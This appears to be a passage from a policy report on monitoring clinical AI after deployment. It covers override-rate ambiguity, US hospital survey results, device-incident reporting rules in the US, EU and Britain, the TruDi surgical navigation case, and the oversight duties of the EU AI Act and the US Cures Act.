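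The other example would have been much harder to spot from individual scans. After an update to a program that measures lung nodules, an internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change decisions about follow-up. A radiologist who sees one measurement for one patient does not know what the previous version would have produced.

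### When staff notice a problem and say nothing

Clinicians can report concerns through the hospital's ordinary incident-reporting system. The Royal College also recommends that departments discuss AI errors at their regular meetings on radiology mistakes, and that they survey users, which can give early warning of problems an audit has missed. Serious incidents also go to the regulator.

An illustrative case in the guidance shows how these channels can fail even when somebody sees the problem. An emergency department used software to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiographer scanned a child with a bleed inside the skull and noticed the abnormality, but told nobody, assuming the software would mark the scan as urgent. The software was not designed for children, and the radiologist did not find the bleed until several hours later.

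An accuracy audit would have missed this failure if it had covered only the adult scans for which the software was approved. Afterwards, the department kept the software for adults and arranged for every child's head scan to go to the top of the list automatically. This is a better remedy than a reminder to be careful, because it doesn't rely on a busy radiographer remembering which patients the software covers. The Royal College also suggests that radiographers tell radiologists directly about critical findings.

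### Why override rates are ambiguous

A hospital can get an easy measure of a system's performance by counting how often clinicians override it. The computer already records overrides, and nobody has to establish the true diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor after deployment, and Liu and colleagues recommend keeping overrides and users' changes in the audit trail. For drafted text, the equivalent is the edit rate, the share of drafts that clinicians change before using them.

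A low override rate could mean that the system is rarely wrong or that its users rarely notice its errors. Suppose two hospitals each use a system that produces 1,000 outputs, and clinicians at each override 18 of them, a rate of 1.8%. At the first hospital, 20 outputs are wrong and clinicians catch 18, so two errors reach patients. At the second, 90 are wrong and clinicians catch only 18, so 72 errors reach patients.

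High rates of rejection or editing are ambiguous too. Clinicians may be rejecting wrong outputs, distrusting a system that is usually right, or dismissing a correct alert because they have already started treatment. Edit rates also count changes of style, such as replacing "Dear Mr Smith" with "Hi John", the same way as corrections to a dose.

A hospital can resolve much of the ambiguity by having someone else check a random sample of the outputs that clinicians accepted. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors at the hospital with inattentive users and probably none or one at the other. This takes far more work than counting overrides, because the reviewer has to examine all 200 cases without being influenced by the original decision. If the system reads images, the reviewer has to reread each scan.

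Override rates are still useful for deciding when to investigate. If the rate doubles in the week after an update, something has probably changed, though the rate alone cannot show whether it was the software or the way people use it. A steady rate is much less informative, because the system's performance and clinicians' attention could decline together and leave the rate almost unchanged.

### What US hospitals report doing

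The best figures on actual practice come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025 and highlighted how many hospitals had not tested models on their own patients. MedTech Dive reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them on local data for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) also reports the 44% figure.

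Checks were more common a year later. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, while the share doing so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The 2024 survey was the first to cover evaluation or monitoring after launch, which 58% of hospitals reported for all or most models. Including hospitals that had checked only a few models raises the 2024 figures to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring.

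Very few hospitals said they had checked nothing. Most of those that did not report a given check did not know whether it had been done (15% for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring). The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors the models, it is unclear where a nurse should report a concern.

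The positive answers also need some caution. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. More importantly, the questionnaire did not specify how or how often a hospital should evaluate a model, so a hospital that tested its sepsis score once, three years ago, could truthfully report that it had evaluated the score on local data. Such one-time tests may explain why so many hospitals report checks even though *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. The guide gives no count to support that statement.

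Little of this monitoring is published in medical journals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies that evaluated clinical AI after its development. It included only 18, and not all of those involved systems in live use. The direct evidence came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology. The review did not systematically search for hospitals' internal reports, so it would have missed unpublished audits, though other hospitals cannot learn much from those.

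Meanwhile, committees have much more to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 survey and found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was writing clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and 42% of hospitals used AI to draft messages to patients. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of nine of the 16 uses listed. A committee that audited nine uses every three months would carry out 36 audits a year, and more if several products served the same purpose.

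Formal governance has also spread, though perhaps not quickly enough. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a survey of health systems' finance chiefs in which 70% reported some kind of AI governance process in 2025, up from 41% in 2024. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

### A review that found no continuing oversight by clinicians

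None of these surveys measured how much clinicians take part in monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The reviewers also published a six-point checklist to fill this gap.

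The headline goes well beyond that finding. A hospital may have a mechanism that a study doesn't report, particularly if the researchers were mainly interested in the model's accuracy or stopped collecting data soon after launch. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review of how AI projects involve clinical staff, found that researchers often reported this involvement inconsistently and selectively. Yesil does not name the review of 12 studies or explain how its authors selected them, so it is hard to tell what kinds of hospital they represent.

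The sample is also small. Even if 22% of all deployments had a formal mechanism and reported it, a random sample of 12 would contain none of them about one time in 20. A sizeable minority of hospitals could therefore have such a mechanism, but this result would be much less likely if continuing oversight by clinicians were normal and researchers routinely described it.

It is consistent with 58% of US hospitals reporting that they monitor all or most of their models, because a hospital can monitor a model without involving clinicians. For example, a data analyst might produce a monthly accuracy figure that ward staff never see. Such a hospital would detect some declines in accuracy that clinicians could not, but might never learn about the radiographer who assumed that the software would flag a child's scan.

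### Large systems and small hospitals

Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024 show which hospitals check all or most of their predictive models.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

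Hospitals that belonged to a hospital system were 35 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have tested for accuracy, while large hospitals were only nine points more likely than small ones. A small hospital in a hospital system can presumably use the system's committee and analysts, whereas an independent hospital has to find its own.

The gap may be somewhat narrower than it looks. The survey counted evaluations that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a test at a system's main hospital might count for all its members. Such a test is weaker evidence of how well a model works at the smaller members, since the accuracy of the original Epic Sepsis Model varied widely among the nine hospitals in one study.

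Money is part of the explanation. Advisory Board (2025) describes a survey of 182 hospital leaders conducted in late 2025 by Black Book Research, a market research firm. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, and small hospitals planned to spend 2.3%. Large systems also have larger budgets. If a large system's budget were 20 times a small hospital's, it would spend about 60 times as much on AI governance and safety. Some of the necessary work, such as reading a developer's documentation or writing a protocol, costs about the same everywhere.

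Checking a system also takes skill. The University of Michigan had researchers who could validate its sepsis alert. A rural hospital with 25 beds is unlikely to employ anyone who could do the same, and even with more money it would have too few patients. A hospital with 25 relevant X-rays a month would need 16 months to collect the 400 cases needed to show convincingly that disagreement had risen from 3% to 8%. By then the developer might have updated the software.

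Hospitals that use the same product could pool their results. The Royal College encourages UK departments to share audit findings across National Health Service networks and keeps a registry where they can find others using the same software. Pooling works best if everyone audits in the same way, which is difficult when each department chooses its own methods. A checklist that one hospital develops for itself may not transfer easily either. Staff at George Eliot Hospital, an NHS trust in England, drew up a readiness checklist from their own experience with AI. They explain in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* that they assessed it only within that trust and did not try to establish whether it would work elsewhere.

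In the smallest organisations, the clinicians who report problems may also be the people who investigate them. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to follow their organisation's rules for overseeing AI, but adds that smaller organisations may first need to establish some. In a practice with three doctors, the same doctors may write those rules, check the software and use it on patients.

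## Reports of malfunctions and the surgical navigation case

A hospital that finds a fault in an AI system can protect its own patients by switching the system off, but patients at other hospitals benefit only if somebody also tells the developer or the regulator. In the United States, the legal duty to report faults in software that counts as a medical device falls mainly on developers and hospitals. The doctor or nurse who saw the failure may report it but does not have to.

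### Who must report in the United States

The American reporting rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). An event is reportable if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A false negative that delayed stroke treatment could therefore qualify. User error counts too, so a hospital can't leave out an event just because a clinician used the software wrongly.

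The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises the duties. The table leaves out importers and adds the position of those who have no duty.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Developer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
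| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and developer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Developer, or FDA if the developer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Malfunctions that hurt nobody | Nobody, but it may tell the FDA | None |
| Doctor's office | Nothing | Nobody, but it may tell the FDA | None |
| Individual clinician | Nothing | Nobody, but they may tell the FDA | None |

The hospital's deadline runs from the day it "becomes aware" of the event, which the regulation defines as when any of its medical personnel, including nurses and affiliated doctors, obtain the information. If a nurse learns that a monitoring program may have missed a cardiac arrest and tells nobody, the ten days can run out before the hospital's safety staff hear of it. Hospitals must have written procedures for identifying such events promptly, but Part 803 places no personal duty on the nurse.

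Developers, unlike hospitals, must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The current online text, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires them to act on information "from any source", so a phone call from a ward is enough. A hospital's complaint may therefore oblige the developer to file a report that the hospital had no duty to make itself. But the developer, which has an interest in the answer, judges whether a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm.

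These rules would have done little about the sepsis alert in Michigan, even if everyone had treated it as a regulated device. The nurses complained about too many false alarms. With no death or serious injury to report, the hospital could have switched the alert off without telling anyone.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also puts the main duty to report on developers. They must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, within 10 days if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. An incident counts as serious if it might have led to such harm, even if it did not. Governments must encourage clinicians to report incidents. The Regulation does not require clinicians to do so, but some countries' laws do.

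Two parts of the Regulation suit AI better than the American rules do. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance as well as a malfunction. Developers must also report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious, if the increase could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A rise in false alarms could qualify, if hospitals reported enough of them for the developer to notice the rise.

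Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires hospitals, which it calls deployers, to monitor a high-risk AI system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the developer first and then the authorities. The Medical Device Regulation does not impose an EU-wide reporting duty on hospitals.

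Article 73 of the AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. For AI systems that are medical devices, it limits this requirement to breaches of the law on fundamental rights, because the Medical Device Regulation already covers harm to health. A developer would report a missed tumour under the Medical Device Regulation, but the AI Act could also require a report if the program broke anti-discrimination law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including this one, do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

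In Britain, clinicians and patients can report suspected problems with medicines and devices, including software, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians, but developers must report serious incidents by law. Clinicians and patients can report a faulty AI device only if they suspect that it was at fault.

### The TruDi navigation system

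Sinus surgeons work close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. A navigation system tracks the tip of the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

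Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after this change. In TruDi's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Reportedly, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

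Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is right, the display failed to warn him, but a court has sealed the records and Reuters could not check them.

Fernihough's suit alleges that the surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, warned the company of unresolved issues before it added the AI. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. If he did, a clinician spotted a problem before the product's release, but he is said to have told only the company selling it. The suit also alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

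Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI.

Integra is right about the limits of what the reports can prove. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons also performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, the risk per operation did not change. The reports do not show how many operations took place, because people file them only when something goes wrong. Some of the increase could also come from duplicates, since the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, or from surgeons becoming more willing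 to report. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail and cannot be used alone to assign blame.

If the screen shows an instrument in the wrong position, the AI may not be the cause. The tracking equipment could be faulty, staff could have aligned the patient's head with the scan incorrectly, or ordinary software could have failed. To find the cause, an investigator would need the system's logs for the operation, the software version, a record of whether the surgeon was using the AI feature, and independent evidence of where the instrument was. Investigators could also compare injury rates between software versions if they knew how many operations used each one.

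A 2023 recall provides firmer evidence that TruDi could display a wrong position. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent wrote to customers in September 2023 about a mismatch between the displayed and actual position of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument. The fault affected two models of curette used with version 2.3.1 of the software. Possible consequences included a cerebrospinal fluid leak and damage to the base of the skull. Surgeons had to stop using those curettes with the system until they had version 2.3.2. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change".

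The recall confirms a fault of the kind that many of the reports allege, and attributes it to software. But the recall record does not mention AI, and it concerns curettes, whereas Ralph and Fernihough had operations in which the surgeon widens the sinus openings with a balloon. The recall therefore does not settle either lawsuit. A surgeon may notice that the display is wrong in one operation, but probably could not tell that the fault lies in one combination of instrument and software version. Finding that out requires comparisons across instruments and versions, which a developer can make.

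### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA publishes device reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. It has no simple marker for AI, so researchers have to match the reports to lists of AI devices. Their totals vary with the list, the period and the matching method.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. This percentage does not measure how many of the failures the AI caused, because some of the 115 reports may concern ordinary code, such as a screen that froze, and some of the others may describe an AI error that the reporter did not recognise.

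Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that patients use at home with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in its table the four largest product categories account for only 82%. The database therefore contains relatively little about systems whose outputs clinicians review, such as image readers.

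The reports lack much of the information an investigator would want. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, so researchers cannot tell whether a program is failing in one hospital with unusual patients or everywhere. The date was missing from 32%. According to the paper, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, although its counts work out at 65%. The figure for devices in general was 43%.

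The outcome categories are unreliable as evidence about AI. Both reported deaths were of people who used the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated no link to the device. In another case, a patient whose heart-scan analysis was negative later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The developer investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this event. The label seems legally correct, since a device can contribute to an injury through user error, but counting injuries would be a misleading way to judge the algorithm.

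Most AI devices do not appear in the database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found 489 adverse events involving 36 devices, or 5.2% of the devices studied. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked up 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 826 of them (91%).

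An absence of reports could mean that a device is safe, that few hospitals use it, or that nobody recognises its failures. Recalls in the same study suggest that devices without reports are not always safe. Developers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those had no report or notice. The researchers' search may have missed some reports or notices filed under other names. Even so, it seems developers often find faults by routes other than public reports, such as testing their own products. Reports are still informative, since developers had recalled 27% of the devices with a report or notice and under 3% of those without.

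Developers also investigate most of the reports they receive, and outsiders can rarely check their conclusions. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

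The FDA now has fewer specialists to assess medical AI devices. Current and former staff say that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for this work left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

### A form designed for broken hardware

eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* lists the information that a hospital must supply. It includes the device's lot number, expiry date and approximate age, the dates it was implanted and removed, and whether the hospital returned it to the developer. These details are useful if a batch of hip implants is cracking. The list has no item for the alert threshold, the type of scanner that supplied the images, or a recent change in the hospital's record system. A hospital can add such details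 to the free-text description if it knows they matter.

The form is even less suited to reporting a decline in performance. The program described earlier that predicted deaths in intensive care lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data-management software. The form has fields for a patient's age, sex and weight, but the decline affected many patients. It also has fields for the date and outcome of the event, but the hospital might know only the month in which the figures began to worsen, and may be unable to say whether any one patient would have fared better with a correct prediction.

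The legal definition of a malfunction is less of an obstacle than the reporting form. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on its label. Software labeled as having 97% sensitivity has arguably malfunctioned if its sensitivity is now 85%. But someone has to measure that drop, because no single missed case is evidence of it.

Babic and colleagues give a similar example. A device estimates an 80% probability that a patient has a disease, but the patient does not have it. This should happen to one patient in five, so it is not a malfunction. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. About 20 patients should have been free of the disease, with a standard deviation of four, but 70 were. Yet if each of those 70 patients saw a different doctor, no doctor would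 have had a reason to file a report.

The researchers suggest that developers should update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. These updates would cover changes that no clinician could see, but only if the developer knew about them. Babic and colleagues accept that a system's patient population may change without its developer's knowledge.

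### Why clinicians do not report

To report an AI failure, a clinician must first recognise that AI was involved. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a review of such reports, lists three reasons why device problems in general are under-reported. The first is failure to connect a harm with a device, and the others are not knowing how to report and a common culture of not reporting.

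AI makes the connection harder to see. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) note in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, that staff are not always aware of the AI tools in their own workflow. Patients and relatives, who are often the first to notice harm, usually cannot see them. If software leaves a scan low on the radiologist's list and the patient deteriorates while waiting, the family will complain about the delay. The hospital will record the complaint as a staffing problem unless someone asks how the list was ordered.

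Clinicians may also see a problem that nobody regards as reportable. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. The doctors do not complain to the developer, so the developer has nothing to pass on, and the FDA never learns that the product does not work. Nobody has broken a rule in this example, and the same would be true of the nurses who dismissed false sepsis alerts for years.

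Fear of blame probably deters clinicians from reporting AI failures more than hardware failures. Unlike a nurse reporting a broken infusion pump, a doctor who reports that a wrong AI output reached a patient also has to admit having accepted it. In *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its concerns for 2026 and a culture of blame eighth. Its chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, told HIT Consultant that when clinicians do not feel safe raising concerns, "early warning signs of risk can be overlooked". ECRI recommends a "just culture" and wants hospitals to encourage staff to speak up about AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*.

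American law gives some protection to people who report malfunctions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the hospital or its staff caused the harm. The FDA removes the names of voluntary reporters before it publishes anything. But a hospital's own report must include the name, telephone number and occupation of the person who first raised the problem, and the disclosure rules don't address how a clinician's employer or colleagues may react. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider legal safe harbours for organisations that share information about AI failures.

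Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, argue that physicians are "uniquely positioned" to detect subtle performance problems, including the effects of data drift, and that hospitals should build feedback into routine work. Their commentary offers no measurements. The claim about drift is hard to reconcile with how little one clinician's caseload can reveal and with the heart-sound experiment, in which few participants reported the decline unprompted. The case for making feedback easy is stronger, because a surgeon may well notice that the display shows an instrument in the wrong place.

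### Duke's flag and ECRI's network

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary system for reporting safety incidents. According to Joyce and colleagues, flagged reports go to the usual safety reviewers, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team, and the two people accountable for the tool. They record the severity, root cause and remedy, even when nobody was harmed. A separate register holds complaints about usability, fairness or workflow, so the doctors with the useless triage tool could report it there. Dashboards show how often each tool causes problems and where.

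This gives clinicians the missing category without making them learn a new system. But staff who do not suspect AI may not tick the flag. Some other health systems have a specialist examine every report that might involve AI, which could catch more of these cases but take more time. One of the white paper's three authors works on Duke's programme, and the paper does not report how many events were flagged or what share proved to involve AI. It draws on a workshop and conversations with experts, so it describes what well-resourced hospitals are trying but does not test whether these approaches work.

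*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals hold case conferences on AI failures, as doctors already do for deaths and complications. This would lower the threshold further by including near misses and events in which the AI's contribution is "uncertain but plausible". That standard suits bedside clinicians, who rarely have more than a suspicion, and leaves it to people with access to the system's records to reconstruct what happened.

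Outside the hospital, clinicians can now report AI errors directly to ECRI, which extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover them in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network is free and confidential, and has taken reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. It accepts reports of any AI output that a clinician suspects was wrong, even if the clinician caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI says that its clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and alert developers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

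ECRI's network addresses two gaps in the FDA's system. It accepts reports about AI tools in general, so a doctor can report a note-writing program that falls outside device law. It also replies to people who send reports, which gives them a reason to do so again. However, ECRI cannot compel anyone to report, and it tells hospitals to keep using the official channels.

ECRI announced the extension together with a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. About 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of responses, an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and consists largely of people who hear about errors secondhand, so the survey is a poor measure of how often AI fails. The share who were unsure is more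 informative, because hospitals employ these managers to know about such failures.

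## What European and American rules expect of clinicians

Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, but other rules apply earlier, when a clinician decides whether to use an AI output. The EU's AI Act requires developers and hospitals to make clinicians' oversight possible. American federal law exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations, and Texas requires practitioners to review certain records made with AI. None of these laws sets a minimum share of AI errors that clinicians must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they do catch.

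### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Most software that reads scans or advises on diagnosis counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in their hospital compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, also expect programs that triage patients to count as high-risk.

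The article lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do. The left-hand column below condenses that list. The right-hand column, which is not from the Act, shows what a clinician would need for each item.

| The developer must enable the overseer to | A clinician would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Enough patients, and news of their eventual diagnoses |
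| Remain aware of automation bias | An awareness strong enough to change decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | To know, for example, whether a displayed 0.50 is a probability |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | To notice the error and have time to act on it |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Authority to stop it |

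Monitoring for unexpected performance is the hardest of these requirements to meet at the bedside, because a fall in accuracy shows up only across many patients. The requirement on automation bias is the easiest for a developer to meet on paper. A developer might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, and Article 14 does not require evidence that doctors who have read the warning catch more errors.

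Article 14 of the Act generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for software that reports a head scan as normal.

Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the developer's instructions, monitor how it works and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

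The hospital may organise this oversight as it likes. It could ask radiologists to judge single outputs and a data analyst to track accuracy across the department, which would suit what each of them can see. It could also name every doctor who uses the software as an overseer and do nothing more. Whether that would satisfy the Act depends largely on the meaning of "necessary support", since Article 26 does not specify how much time or how many staff this requires.

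Neither article places a duty on employed doctors or nurses, whose obligations come from their contracts, their professional rules and the law of negligence. A doctor who owns a practice and uses an AI system there counts as a deployer, because the Act applies that term to anyone who uses such a system professionally and under their own authority. The doctor must then assign oversight to someone competent and trained, and in a small practice this will often be the doctor themselves.

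Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for this. They argue that hospitals should start training clinicians now, because clinicians cannot oversee a system without understanding its capabilities and limits. They are surely right about training, but their guide also treats clinical judgement as "the primary safeguard for patient safety", and training can't give a doctor information about how other doctors' patients fared.

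### Training, and when the duties begin

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has also required developers and hospitals to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who use AI have sufficient AI literacy. This rule covers every kind of AI system, including note-writing programs that may fall outside the high-risk class.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article 4 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The draft replaced the duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. This change would have less effect on high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires the people who oversee them to have training. Article 4 matters more for other systems, and for high-risk systems until Article 26 applies.

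The Digital Omnibus has since extended those years. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing before the amendment, give August 2026 as the date on which the high-risk duties become enforceable. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage of patients, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

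Even then, the rules will reach hospitals gradually. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older image reader for years without Article 26 applying.

Articles 14 and 26 might also stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate revision of device law, to move devices to a part of the AI Act's annex for products that these articles do not directly cover. Any equivalent requirements would then have to come from device law. The existing Medical Device Regulation already requires developers to manage risks and follow their products after sale, but it has nothing like Article 26's requirement that hospitals appoint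 overseers with training and authority.

### Software that American law leaves to the clinician

In the United States, the first thing to settle is whether a program is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, takes software for clinicians out of the definition if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
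2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

A program that reads CT scans fails the first condition, even if it displays its reasons clearly, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. A program that compares a prescription with the patient's recorded allergies and a published guideline, and shows the doctor both, could meet all four.

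The first condition has the odd result that device regulation covers some of the outputs clinicians are best placed to check, since a radiologist can compare the software's reading with the scan. One reason for the condition is that nobody can follow the calculation that turns millions of pixels into a probability, whereas a doctor can read a guideline. For all other software, whether device regulation applies depends largely on the fourth condition.

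The FDA's guidance of January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency applies the test. It recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it.

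The 2026 version is more lenient than its predecessor towards software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A doctor shown one treatment has less reason to compare options than a doctor shown three, and has to think of any alternatives unaided. Doctors most need to do this when the software is wrong about there being only one appropriate option.

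### What an independent review would take

The Cures Act requires the software to let doctors review the stated basis for its output, but does not require them to do so. A developer can stay outside device regulation without showing that doctors carry out the review. This exemption is safe only if clinicians have the time and skill for the review, and if the review would reveal an error.

The FDA considers time mainly in terms of how urgent the medical decision is. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still counts as a device, because the clinician may not have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. A full schedule can also leave too little time. If a doctor sees 25 patients a day, the software makes two recommendations for each, and examining the basis for each recommendation properly takes 90 seconds, reviewing all 50 would take 75 minutes a day. The doctor could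 skip most of these reviews even if none of the decisions were urgent.

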